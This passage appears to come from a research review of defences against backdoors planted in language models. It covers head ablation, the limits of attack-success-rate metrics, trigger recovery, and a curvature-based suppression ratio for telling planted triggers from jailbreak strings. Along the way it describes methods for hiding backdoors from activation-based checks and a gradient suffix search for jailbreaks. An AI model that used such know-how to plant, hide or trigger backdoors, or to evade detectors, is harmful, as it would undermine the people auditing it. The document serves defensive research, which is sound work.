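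The target behaviour differs too. Adding "Aha" changes one word at the start of an answer, and a small shift in the model's scores might be enough to prevent it. A fixed refusal replaces the whole answer and can draw on the model's existing ability to refuse. Results from Yu, Zhou and colleagues confirm that the behaviour or its trigger matters, because their three backdoors in Llama-2 ended at 3.5%, 9.7% and 69.5% after the same number of removals. They changed both the trigger and the behaviour, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

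ToxScreen contains more evidence that the backdoor's behaviour matters. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by training models to match the clean model's activations and outputs on untriggered prompts. In the models that remained usable, sentiment backdoors still reached an average ASR of about 68%, but refusal backdoors reached only about 9%, compared with 39% under ordinary poisoned training. Apparently, suppressing refusal requires changes that also affect untriggered prompts, while a change of tone can be kept more separate from them. This is hard to reconcile with the pruning test, in which refusal suppression looked more self-contained than the change of tone.

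These experiments also plant backdoors by different methods, from LoRA and full fine-tuning to corrupted feedback and, in Gaperon, poisoned pretraining text. No experiment varies the method while keeping the model, behaviour, trigger and ablation the same. ToxScreen would be a good starting point for such a comparison because it includes both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The ASR can make an ablation look more effective than it is. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a reproduction of the fixed-refusal experiment. In Llama-2, removing 32 heads lowered the exact-match ASR from 99.6% to 65.2%. But 58 of the 256 answers were refusals with different wording, such as "We are sorry", and a judge that counted every refusal still put the rate at about 99%. In Qwen2.5, the ablation restored some good answers, but answers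 to ordinary prompts began to get worse after only two heads were removed.

### Recovering the trigger

SafeSeek's search needs the trigger, which most defenders would first have to find. Hughes and colleagues ranked the planted trigger against random tokens by attack success rate, and it came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

A high rank for the trigger is not always informative. In the Llama-3.1-8B model with suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked first with an attack success rate of 97%, but the median random token reached 53%. In the Qwen3-4B safety filter, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe". That model may have learned to react to almost any extra token in the trigger's position, in which case its backdoor neurons would respond to all of them. The trigger ranked only 23rd in the OLMo safety filter and 345th in the Qwen3-4B model with suppressed refusals.

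The gradient-based searches never found a trigger, and they had goals that many other strings can achieve. One search changes a five-token suffix step by step to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Another also reduces the activation along the model's refusal direction.

### The curvature score

To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreak strings, Hughes and colleagues measure how a candidate changes the link between the model's weights and its behaviour. They start with a readout of the behaviour,

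B(θ, x) = h · d

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers, x for the input vectors, h for the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and position, and d for a direction of length 1 that represents refusal. A large B means that the model is inclined to refuse. For other attacks, d represents the corresponding behaviour, such as negative sentiment.

They then take the mixed second derivative,

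M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

M is a matrix with one row per weight and one column per input coordinate. Each entry measures how much a small change in that coordinate alters that weight's influence on B. The score σ₁ is the largest singular value of M, which is the most the gradient ∂B/∂θ can change per unit length of a small change in the input. M is too large to store, so the program finds σ₁ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by M and its transpose. Each multiplication takes about two backward passes.

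For a candidate trigger c, the suppression ratio is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

As an example, suppose a model has one weight θ and one input coordinate x, and B = sθx, where s is how active the refusal mechanism is. Then M is s, so a trigger that lowers s from 1 to 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.2. Hughes and colleagues expect a real trigger to have a low ratio because it routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so the weights there lose their influence. In the model with the Biden backdoor, the other politicians' names that activated the backdoor had ratios of 0.14 to 0.22.

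Most random tokens with a high ASR had ratios above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had ratios below that. A defender could therefore shortlist candidates by ASR and discard those with a high ratio. The same check could indicate whether DeCNIP's stand-in strings act through the backdoor or are ordinary jailbreaks.

The evidence for this separation is still weak. Hughes and colleagues give the threshold as 0.70 in their method description and 0.80 in their results, without explaining the change. If they chose 0.80 after seeing the data, the filter will probably do worse on new models. Their plot also averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, which can hide individual triggers with high ratios. Part of their reasoning also conflicts with the separation, because they say that a trigger gives M one dominant direction, which on its own would suggest a larger σ₁,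 not a smaller one.

Hughes and colleagues cite *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) as the basis for the approach, and its results offer some support. The paper's detector distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly on three language-model backdoors, including one designed to evade activation-based detectors. However, it classifies individual inputs and does not have to find an unknown trigger.

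The curvature score also ranks inputs, not units, so a defender cannot use it to choose which units to prune. But calculating σ₁ can also give the matching direction in weight space, which identifies the weights whose influence on the behaviour changes most with the input. Comparing that direction with and without a recovered trigger might produce a shortlist of neurons, which the defender could then test by ablation.
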